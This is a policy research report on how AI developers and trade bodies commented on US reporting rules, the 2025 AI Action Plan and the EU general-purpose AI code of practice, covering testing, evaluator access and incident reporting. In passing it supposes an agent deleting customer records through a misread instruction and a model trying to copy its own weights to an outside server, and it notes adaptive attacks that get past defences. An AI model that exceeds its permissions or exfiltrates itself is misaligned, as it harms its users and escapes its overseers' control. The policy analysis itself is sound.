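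The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* on 11 September 2024 and accepted comments for a month. It was a proposed rule rather than a request for information. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* and Mondaq's *US Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* give the rule's main terms.

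| Question | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations |
| Which computing clusters? | Those with connections of 300 gigabits a second or faster that can perform at least 10^20 operations a second |
| How often? | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months |
| What happens next? | The Bureau sends questions, and the firm has 30 days to answer |
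| What would it ask about? | Development plans, ownership, security, test results and other matters of safety and reliability |

A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for models. Real training is less efficient, and at 40% of full speed it would take about 29 days. The rule would thus have covered any facility that could train a reportable model within about a month, including one owned by a cloud company that rents out its computers and trains no models of its own.

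The proposal would have required developers to report the results of their red-team tests. It would not have let outsiders run tests, nor would it have made developers wait for approval before release. The government would have learned who was building the most powerful models and how well those models were protected. A firm that had done very little testing could have complied by reporting what little it had done, though the Bureau's follow-up questions might have embarrassed it.

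CCIA (2024) responded in October with a list of amendments. It said it appreciated the Bureau's efforts to ensure that models were safe and reliable, and offered its comments in support of them. It asked to report once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and for a process that was "tailored, appropriate, and subject to necessary safeguards". Its position on disclosure to a regulator is coded *asks to narrow*.

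The effect of changing the reporting frequency depends on which option the Bureau chose. With quarterly reports covering the next six months, a training run planned well in advance would appear in two reports in a row. If firms reported every six months instead, it would normally appear once, and they would file half as many reports. An annual report covering only the next six months would leave a gap, because a company could plan a run in August, start it in September and finish the model before its next report in January. To close the gap, the Bureau would have had to make firms report further ahead or notify it of new plans as they arose.

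In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to computing thresholds. Half of the respondents to the British white paper had made the same complaint. Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, because a better training method can produce a capable model with fewer operations, and a huge model may be harmless. The British government defended using computing power on the grounds that a regulator has little else to go on before a model exists. That defence is stronger for a reporting duty than for a ban or a licence, because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold has only done some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious failure, since the government would not hear about it.

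Confidentiality was a harder problem. The Bureau asked for views on how it should collect and store the data, which would have included the training plans and security arrangements of every leading American developer and would have been very useful to a foreign intelligence service. BSA had cited confidentiality to NIST as a reason to keep red teaming in-house. A reporting duty requires companies to give information to the government, so they could ask only to report less or to have the data better protected.

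The rule's legal basis was also open to challenge. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the Bureau relied mainly on the executive order and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence. The Bureau already used the Act to survey industries that matter to the military, and it proposed adding AI to the regulations on those surveys. Critics at a March 2024 House of Representatives hearing, titled "White House Overreach on AI", had argued that the president was stretching an emergency law to regulate a new technology. That argument would have been stronger against a rule that restricted what companies could build. The proposed rule was closer to the Bureau's existing surveys because it collected information, although it would have made reporting a permanent quarterly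 duty rather than an occasional one.

The Bureau defended its proposal in similar terms, saying the reports would help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems and would build on the Bureau's long experience with surveys.

Anthropic had in effect argued for such a rule more than a year earlier, in its 2023 submission to the NTIA. It recommended that developers register large models with their national government before training began, giving each model's specifications, computing infrastructure, expected completion date and safety plans. It wanted the registry to have the highest available level of protection. This report therefore codes Anthropic as *supports as binding* on disclosure to a regulator. Its proposal was stricter than the Bureau's in one respect, because the Bureau would have asked about plans at fixed intervals without requiring developers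 to register each model before training.

CCIA's argument changed when the duty became compulsory. When NIST asked about voluntary testing, CCIA discussed what science could not yet measure and offered its members' help. When the Bureau proposed a legal duty, CCIA endorsed the aim but asked for fewer reports. It did not reject the underlying practice in either submission. The difference may partly reflect the questions, since NIST had asked about methods and the Bureau about timing, storage and thresholds. But it also suggests that a trade body's friendly answer to a request for information is a poor guide to how it will respond to a binding rule on the same subject.

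President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Bureau had not issued a final rule, and it appears not to have issued one since. The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule but left the Defense Production Act in place. There is little reason to credit the objectors with this outcome, since CCIA had asked for amendments and an election ended the project. Six weeks later, Anthropic (2025) advised the new White House on how to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" in AI.

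### The 2026 request on AI agents

The AI Safety Institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In early 2026 it asked how to secure AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing files with little supervision, and by March it had received more than 80 substantive comments. CCIA, BSA, ITI and several other trade bodies again wanted voluntary guidance that was not too prescriptive, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. Amazon and Microsoft were among the many respondents who wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that usually opposes regulation, praised the request in *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* for recognising that safety and security are linked.

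Respondents had become more specific about testing. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Researchers at Princeton University argued that agents used in critical infrastructure should work correctly at least 99.9% of the time and proposed ways to measure this. CSET and another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, cited attacks that adapt to a system's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. A developer that tests an agent only against a fixed list of known attacks could therefore greatly overestimate the agent's safety. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

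The most notable shift was on incidents. Anthropic and Microsoft said that the federal government's definitions of a security incident do not fit harm caused by an authorised agent. US law on federal information security mostly addresses people who act without permission. Suppose a company lets an agent manage its files, and the agent misreads an instruction and deletes the customer records. The company might conclude that it had no security incident to record, because nobody broke in and the agent had permission to delete files.

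Anthropic (2026) called the questions in the request "urgent". An updated definition would bring more events within incident reporting, whereas companies commenting on a definition usually ask for a narrower one. But the request was about guidance, and a company can favour a broader definition without accepting a duty to report every event that meets it. On the definition alone, the closest code for both companies is *supports as voluntary*.

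## The 2025 US AI Action Plan request

President Trump's return to office in January 2025 makes it possible to check whether companies' stated positions change with the government they address. Several firms that had advised the Biden administration on testing and reporting wrote to the Trump administration a year or two later, after Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and told officials to write an AI Action Plan.

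The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took comments on the AI Action Plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025. In the notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), officials asked for "the highest priority policy actions" and let respondents raise any AI topic in up to 15 pages. The notice contained no draft plan or list of questions. Officials suggested about 20 topics, including risks, regulation and safety standards, but did not mention incident reporting, liability or state law.

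The officials who issued the request said the plan would ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private innovation, and that Biden's order had imposed such requirements. A company that wanted a new legal duty could propose one, but its audience would have been officials who had just called the previous ones a mistake.

### Ten thousand comments, mostly about copyright

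NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected the replies, published 10,068 after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank IFP, individuals sent 9,313 of them. About 95% of the individual comments concerned AI and copyright, and more than 90% were very short. IFP counted 721 submissions from organisations. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 755, which equals the total minus the individual submissions.

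IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the organisations' submissions. Of these, 1,129 dealt with infrastructure and 605 with evidence about the risks of AI. The latter included proposals to require testing by developers or outside auditors and to set up incident reporting. The leading AI developers tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and international engagement, and to avoid the topic of evidence about risks. But a proposal to test whether models can help with biological weapons could equally be classed as "security", so the individual submissions are a better guide to what each firm wanted.

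### What the companies asked for

OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". They would share what they learned about risks, and agencies would be able to test models on their own secure premises. In return, participating companies would get easier routes to government contracts, strong protection for the information they shared, and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. OpenAI's example of such a state rule was SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for the largest models, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

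If a state required yearly outside audits of these models, developers that joined OpenAI's scheme would be exempt, while others would have to hire auditors. That would give developers a stronger reason to join than the word "voluntary" implies. However, OpenAI did not name any test that a participant would have to allow, or any consequence if a model did badly. A company might therefore gain the exemption by sharing very little, and neither the state nor the federal government would have a binding safety duty to enforce against it.

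OpenAI wanted a federal law that would remove state duties without replacing them with federal ones. Meyer (2025) wrote in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that OpenAI did not want federal legislation, which is only partly right because OpenAI acknowledged that overriding state law would take an act of Congress.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also called for the federal government to override state laws that affect frontier models. Google wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to develop voluntary evaluations, and proposed that a developer's home government do the testing and other countries accept the results. Developers would not have to repeat the same test in every market, but foreign regulators would give up the chance to check a model for themselves.

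On liability, Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it, and that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". The principle does not fully support the conclusion, because a developer controls how it trains a model and which safety filters it adds. If a user obtains instructions for a weapon because a filter was poor, the developer had the most control over the step that failed.

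Google preferred that developers describe their models in model cards and technical reports, as most already did. It asked the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around a model's protections.

Anthropic was the only one of the three to mention a possible legal duty to test. It wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". The government would first need the means to gather and weigh that evidence. In the same document, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic accepted a duty in principle but did not explain how much evidence would be enough to trigger it.

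It also asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which was facing heavy staff cuts, and to encourage companies to share more about how they develop, test and protect their models.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by government | *Supports as voluntary* | *Supports as voluntary* | *Supports as voluntary* |
| Testing by the developer | No duty proposed | No duty proposed | *Supports as binding*, once there is evidence of critical risk |
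| Disclosure | *Supports as voluntary* | *Supports as voluntary* | *Supports as voluntary* |
| Liability for misuse by others | *Asks to narrow*: protection for firms that take part | *Asks to narrow*: should not fall on developers | *Does not address* |
| Federal override of state law | In favour, for rules on frontier model security | In favour, for laws that affect frontier models | *Does not address* |

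Meta devoted most of its submission to open models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's warning that export controls on these models would take the United States out of the race with China and let Chinese companies "set the AI standard". Meta also complained that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Microsoft asked for a better electricity grid, access to public data for training, help with workers' skills, and laws against deepfake fraud. Neither outlet reported a position from Meta or Microsoft on government testing or on liability for misuse.

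Platformer searched the submissions for the word "safety" and did not find it in Meta's. It found the word once each in Google's and OpenAI's, and in Anthropic's only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. The count for OpenAI is too low, since the word appears at least three times. Counting the word is also a poor way to measure what a company wants. Anthropic hardly used it but was the only one of the four developers to bring up a testing requirement.

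### The campaign against state laws

Support for federal law overriding state AI laws extended well beyond AI developers. The trade body CCIA wanted federal law to "fully preempt" state law on the development and deployment of frontier models, according to Biometric Update. Just Security listed Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, among the supporters of preemption. Uber and JPMorgan Chase also asked for it.

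In the talk *The White House AI Action Plan*, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute argued that when companies complain in these requests of a "fragmented" regulatory environment, they mean that states might take meaningful action and should be stopped. The complaint has some basis, because a firm that must follow fifty different definitions of a high-risk system will spend money on lawyers without making anyone safer. OpenAI cited as evidence the 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, though most bills never become law.

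A company's proposed replacement for state law is a better indication of its motive. A company that objects only to inconsistency between states should accept one strict national rule. OpenAI proposed a voluntary scheme. Google wanted a "unified national framework" focused on national security, but Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* noted that it was unclear what this framework should look like. This suggests that OpenAI objected to the duties themselves as well as to their variation between states, while Google's proposal doesn't show whether it did too.

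Advocates of stricter safety rules asked for more, but their language was almost as deferential. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) began by strongly agreeing with the White House that good policy could secure American leadership, then warned that AI was "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". GovTech reported that the group wanted third parties to conduct national security audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) quoted Trump's executive order approvingly and promised policies that would make AI a source of "national strength". It also wanted powerful systems to remain reliable and under human control.

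A company's patriotic tone is weak evidence that it had changed its mind, because groups that wanted tighter rules also flattered the administration. Google wrote that policymakers had long paid too much attention to risk, "a dynamic that is beginning to shift under the new Administration". But it also recommended keeping the Biden-era risk-management guidelines for national security uses of AI.

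### Which positions changed

OpenAI's position on testing had changed little since early 2024, when it recommended outside testers but no duty to use them. Its position on regulation had changed more. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had "begged for AI regulation many times", whereas the company now wanted protection from state bills.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. NIST had asked about testing methods and had no power over state law, and OpenAI replied a few days before SB 1047 was introduced. OpenAI opposed that bill in August 2024, while Biden was still president, in a letter from its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, which argued that rules for frontier models belonged at the federal level. OpenAI therefore did not adopt its dislike of state rules to please Trump, but it did drop its demand for federal rules.

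An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon gave some support to the strategic explanation for that omission. Transformer quoted Roon defending the submission: "I think they are crafting their communication to the audience here". Roon did not claim to have written the submission, so this is an informed guess. If it is right, OpenAI might still accept a federal testing law that it no longer thought worth requesting.

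Anthropic weakened two of its positions between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 it asked the government to mandate external red teaming before release and to register large models before training. In 2025 it asked only that government testing continue under voluntary agreements, and that officials find ways to "encourage" disclosure. The 2025 notice explicitly invited comments on risks and regulation, so the difference in what the two requests asked is a poor explanation for the change.

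The change of president cannot explain all of it, however. Anthropic wrote of "encouraging" third-party red teaming in mid-2024, months before the election. It also asked the new administration for things it might well refuse, such as preserving an institute Biden had created and tightening the limits on chip exports. The submission looks like a smaller version of Anthropic's earlier programme, recast as national security policy.

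Microsoft's position changed in emphasis at most. In 2024 it proposed a partnership with government on biological and nuclear risks. It has since agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and its British counterpart test its frontier models, as Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* explains. Google and xAI also agreed to government testing before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

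In March 2024 Meta "strongly" supported work on evaluations and external validation, but a year later it apparently left the subject out. Three explanations fit this omission. The earlier request was about the risks of open models, so testing was hard to avoid. Meta may also have left the matter to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The *FMF Response* (2025) dealt with the science of testing. Or Meta may have noticed that Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris a month before the deadline.

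Meta kept its position on open models, which matter more to its business. It had earlier argued that restricting them would let other countries take the lead, as The Decoder reported, and it told Trump's officials the same. In August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that American "restrictions" were benefiting "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

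CCIA had told the Biden administration that evaluation methods were immature and that it wanted fewer reports. Its call for full federal override was new but did not reverse those positions, and the agencies it had addressed before could not have granted it.

### The Plan of July 2025

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July. The plan is advisory, but Trump signed three binding executive orders the same day on data centre permits, AI exports and what he called "woke AI" in government.

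| Subject | What companies had asked for | What the Plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Voluntary tests; Anthropic wanted to keep the institute | The renamed institute is to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers |
| Compulsory testing | Anthropic: yes, if the evidence warrants it | No such duty |
| Disclosure | Google: no broad mandates. Anthropic: a common standard | No duty on developers |
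| Threat information | Anthropic: channels between developers and intelligence agencies | A new centre for sharing information on AI security threats |
| Liability | OpenAI: protection for participants. Google: no developer liability for misuse | No general protection, but a review of Federal Trade Commission cases that might burden innovation |
| State law | OpenAI, Google, CCIA: federal override | No override; agencies may limit funding to states whose AI rules would make it less effective |
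| Open models | Meta: no restrictions | Support for open models |
| Copyright | OpenAI, Google, Meta: freedom to train on public material | Nothing |

The Plan imposed no new safety duty on developers, which suited most of them. But officials had announced that aim before the first comment arrived, so the Plan's agreement with developers' comments is poor evidence that the comments influenced it. The Plan also went beyond what respondents had emphasised. IAPP classed the threat to withhold funding from states and the review of Federal Trade Commission cases among the administration's own ideas, and noted that only a few organisations had cared about "woke AI", which the Plan made a priority. ETO AGORA's copy of the text, *2025 AI Action Plan*, includes an instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk framework.

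The submissions are more likely to have influenced the plan's practical details. Anthropic said many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, and those on testing and sharing threat information do resemble its requests. Anthropic was not satisfied with the plan on disclosure, and called transparency standards for AI development a crucial next step.

The number of people raising an issue had little effect on the Plan. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded were worried about copyright, but the Plan does not mention it. The developers' position on copyright is not in the Plan either, though Trump sympathised with it in his speech at the launch. Many organisations also asked for safeguards on high-risk uses of AI, but IAPP found none in the Plan apart from some work for NIST.

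Officials could not grant OpenAI's request on state law themselves, because only Congress can override state legislation in the way the company wanted. An attempt to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill had already failed. In October 2025 NetChoice (2025), a trade body for internet companies, praised the Plan for identifying the danger of a "fractured, 50-state patchwork". By then industry and the administration were making the same argument, so a submission that repeated it no longer showed which had persuaded the other.

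### Access before release in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. As written, the framework is close to the voluntary testing that OpenAI and Google had proposed in 2025.

The framework worked differently in practice, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing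 to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what access developers give or on what terms.

These events make a developer's cooperation harder to interpret. When OpenAI endorsed voluntary testing in March 2025, it could refuse a test without much risk. A developer that hands over a model today knows that the government can take a product off the market. Its participation would justify the code *supports as voluntary* only if it also said that it favoured the arrangement.

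Anthropic drafted its own AI safety bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

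The court requirement would protect any developer from an arbitrary ban, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after June. It would also make it difficult to stop a model whose dangers are serious but uncertain, or likely to appear only after some months. Leaving evaluators unlicensed would help new ones start work, but no authority would check their competence or independence in advance. In 2023 Anthropic had wanted auditors who understood machine learning and could keep secrets.

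Anthropic's March 2025 submission took no position on state law. Reading that silence as opposition to federal override would have led to a wrong prediction about the 2026 draft. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the wording. The company may have changed its view over the next 19 months, or it may have held the same view in 2025 and chosen not to state it.

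## Drafting the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Unlike the White House's 2025 request, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gave companies drafts to object to. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took written comments on each, and finished the code in July 2025. In notes added to the second and third drafts, they explained many of the changes and often said which kind of respondent had asked for them.

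### What the code adds to the AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough that a failure or misuse could cause damage across the EU. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computational operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024.

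Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act leaves most of the details open. Developers must report incidents "without undue delay", with no set number of days, and Article 55 does not specify whether anyone outside the company must take part in an evaluation.

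CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the code supplies those details. A developer that declines to sign has the same legal duties but must show another way that it fulfils them. Even for developers that sign, the drafters wrote that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

### Three drafts and who could comment

An initial consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. The drafters then met model providers (the Act's term for developers) in a workshop on 23 October, according to IRIS Merlin's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and published their first draft on 14 November. After that, only working group members and observers of the plenary (the assembly of organisations taking part) could comment through the official surveys. They sent 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second.

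These surveys gave respondents little time and little room for legal argument. Respondents had two weeks for the first draft. On the form, *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and had 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, to comment on the draft as a whole. Separate questions covered each section. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and comments were due on 30 March. The final code came out on 10 July, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

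Companies could also reach the drafters through national governments, whose representatives met the drafters during the process. An entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2024), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economics ministry a two-page paper on the second draft on 10 February 2025 and a five-page paper on the third on 8 April, each time after the survey had closed. Microsoft may have told the drafters something different. But the papers name the measures it disliked, and the second paper proposes amendments, so they are unusually easy to compare with the final text.

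### External evaluation

The first draft set a broad duty for signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The testers could include the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and other outsiders.

Providers objected that there were too few qualified evaluators for a strict external testing mandate, and that such testing might be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which they could not release a model until an outsider had approved it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) reports that some respondents wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter requirements than the first draft contained.

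Under their compromise, developers would commit to "having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" if they could not show that their model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market. The commitment would also apply if a developer lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk itself, for example because the necessary knowledge was secret. A developer that searched honestly and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests and explain why.

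The drafters also addressed the fear that developers would need approval before releasing a model. A developer's report to the AI Office would not be due until release, and the developer could disagree with its assessors as long as it recorded the disagreement.

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) made outside assessment the default. Developers "shall ensure" that independent assessors examine every systemic risk the developer has identified, unless the model derives from a safe one or is "similarly safe as or safer than" another model. To qualify as similarly safe, the new model had to score no higher on any relevant test of dangerous capability, have no additional abilities, and create no new kind of danger.

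For example, a cheaper version of a developer's chatbot would not need outside assessors if it could do nothing new and scored no higher than the original on any such test, but it would need them if it were better at finding security holes in software. A model that had not been assessed by outsiders could still be used for comparison if it was on the market before 2 May 2025 and had no known serious flaws, and if the developer knew enough about its safety.

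The drafters were still hearing that evaluators were scarce, so they delayed the outside assessment duty until 2 November 2025. They also let a developer reject an assessor who would not protect its trade secrets, even if no other assessor was available. The developer could then release the model without an outside assessment, but had to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

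Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that technology industry bodies still saw "serious issues" and called the external risk assessments "burdensome". In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft wanted the code to encourage external assessment rather than require it, so its position is coded *supports as voluntary*.

Microsoft proposed encouraging outside assessment only if three conditions were all met: the model posed additional risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. The second draft had required outside assessment if either of the first two conditions was met. Under Microsoft's version, a company with a strong internal safety team would not be encouraged to bring in outside assessors however dangerous its new model was, even though such companies are the most likely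 to build dangerous models.

#### Does the Act let companies choose?

Microsoft argued that the Act requires evaluation but prescribes no method, and that Recital 114 "explicitly allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate". The first point is correct, but the second overstates the recital. This part of the preamble refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing" and does not give that decision to the provider. Internal testing is hardly appropriate if only outsiders have the classified knowledge needed to test for a weapons risk. The code's drafters relied on the same recital to require outside assessment in some cases but not others.

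Microsoft had taken a stricter view of recitals two months earlier. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, it complained that the copyright provisions "conflate recitals of the AI Act with enforceable obligations". The two positions are compatible because a recital can help interpret a law without creating a duty, but it can't create a right to refuse outside testing either.

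A better version of the argument is that a code meant to spell out existing duties should not add new ones. This would count against requiring outside testing of every model, as the first draft seemed to do. It is less persuasive against the third draft, which exempted models no more dangerous than those already on sale, and signing the code was voluntary in any case.

#### Are there enough evaluators?

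The practical argument against requiring external evaluation was that few outsiders could test a model for systemic risk and there were no agreed standards for judging their work. Both were true in 2025. But the lack of standards also affects companies' own tests, as it did when Microsoft and CCIA raised the point with NIST a year earlier. The shortage of evaluators justifies exempting companies that can't find one, as the drafters had already done, but not making the duty optional for everyone.

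interface, a European technology policy think tank, argued that a firm requirement would help to end the shortage, because new evaluators need some certainty of demand before they enter the market. It wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor, and an accreditation scheme to help developers trust them. interface is coded *supports as binding*. The length of the search matters because a company that would prefer not to find an evaluator has little reason to look hard. The third draft suggested a public call of at least two weeks, which is not long for a small organisation to assemble a team for an unfamiliar model.

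#### The final exemptions

The final code kept the duty to use independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 requires them to test the model unless it is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or the developer cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that use an exemption to justify it in their report to the AI Office, and those that hire an evaluator to explain their choice.

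Microsoft failed to make external evaluation optional. The exemptions resemble two of its three conditions, but the drafters had introduced both exemptions in December 2024, in response to complaints about the first draft. They did not add the third, an exemption for companies with enough expertise of their own, which would have mattered most to a large developer.

### What evaluators get to work with

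Under the second draft, developers would have given internal and external evaluators "enough time, model access, engineering support, and compute budget". They would also have worked towards more "grey- and white-box access", meaning partial or full access to a model's internal workings.

Under separate provisions for the period after release, developers of closed models would have to facilitate "secure and non-restrictive access to deployed models" for independent evaluation. They would also have to set up a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who test a model in good faith and follow the rules. Few respondents had objected to the equivalent measure in the first draft, but complaints came once the drafters described the access in more detail. The small number of early objections therefore had not meant that respondents agreed with the measure.

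Microsoft told the German ministry that these expectations went "far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies give selected assessors access subject to strict security and confidentiality rules. It recommended alternatives that do not require such access, including outside research and bug bounties (rewards for finding and reporting flaws). These methods are useful, but outsiders with only the public product often cannot observe how the model behaves without its safety filters. Microsoft is coded *supports as voluntary* on model access.

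The drafters removed "non-restrictive" from the third draft, explaining that respondents had been concerned about it. Access through an API, which lets software send requests to a model on the developer's servers, would be enough. Developers could also set stricter criteria for researchers who wanted a version without certain safeguards.

In other ways, the third draft was more demanding than the second. It listed kinds of access evaluators might need, such as a version of the model without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and permission to train it further to bring out hidden abilities. It gave 20 business days as an example of sufficient time for most evaluations. But developers were to provide only "the lowest level of access sufficient for rigorous model evaluations", and to decide case by case whether evaluators needed to see the model's internals.

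These limits reduce the risk of a leak or theft, but Microsoft still considered the third draft too prescriptive. The company asked the drafters to drop the emphasis on grey- and white-box access and to remove detailed qualifications for evaluators, such as a relevant PhD. Under the draft, evaluators without a PhD could qualify with three years of applied experience or by having designed a widely used test.

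The final code requires developers to give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access after release to:

- the most capable version on the market, with respect to the risk in question;
- that version's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, if there is one;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards against that risk.

This is close to what critics of Microsoft's position wanted. The developer may provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model. The duty does not apply if the model is similarly safe for the same risk.

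However, "adequate" is a vague standard, and the developer publishes the selection criteria and chooses among applicants. For evaluations before a model's release, the drafters partly compensated by requiring developers to tell the AI Office what access and resources external evaluators received, or letting the evaluators report this themselves. The AI Office should therefore be able to find out if a company gives its evaluators two days and no technical help.

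Evaluators also gained protection for publishing their results. A developer may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks). The second draft had suggested a 60-day notice period, and the third a maximum of 30 calendar days.

### Serious incidents and near misses

Incident reporting was less controversial. The drafters found "broad-based agreement across stakeholders" that it belonged in the code, which is unsurprising because Article 55 already requires it. Respondents mainly wanted clearer definitions and deadlines, and the disagreement was about how broad the duty should be.

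Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to actual harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The second draft of the code let developers concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, and its list of these left out violations of fundamental rights. Several respondents objected, and the third draft dropped the passage.

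The drafters then replaced the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines adapted from the Act's separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems.

| What the model contributed to | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days | 5 days |
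| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Grave physical injury short of death | 10 days | 15 days |
| Other serious harm to health, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the third draft, developers had to report incidents "immediately", and no later than set deadlines. The final code keeps only the deadlines. For cybersecurity breaches, the reporting period previously started when the developer learned of the breach. It now starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which could be much later. But Samwald and colleagues also made the duty stricter in places. It now explicitly covers serious harm to mental health. Developers must keep their records for at least five years, up from three years in the third draft and one in the second. After the first report, they must send updates at least every four weeks until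 they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

#### How near misses nearly disappeared

The first draft mentioned near misses in a detailed measure but not in the commitment above it. In the second draft, signatories were "encouraged to also report near-misses". The third included "any known near-misses" in the list of information that developers had to record and report.

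In the summary of its paper, Microsoft asked the drafters to "remove" reporting of near misses, but in its detailed amendment it asked them to make such reporting voluntary. It accepted a duty to report confirmed serious incidents, so its position is coded *asks to narrow*.

Its objection overstates the third draft's scope. The draft covered a near miss only if a similar incident later took place. For example, if a model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server and a firewall stopped it, the developer would not have had to report that attempt by itself. If a second attempt succeeded, the developer would have had to mention the first when explaining what went wrong.

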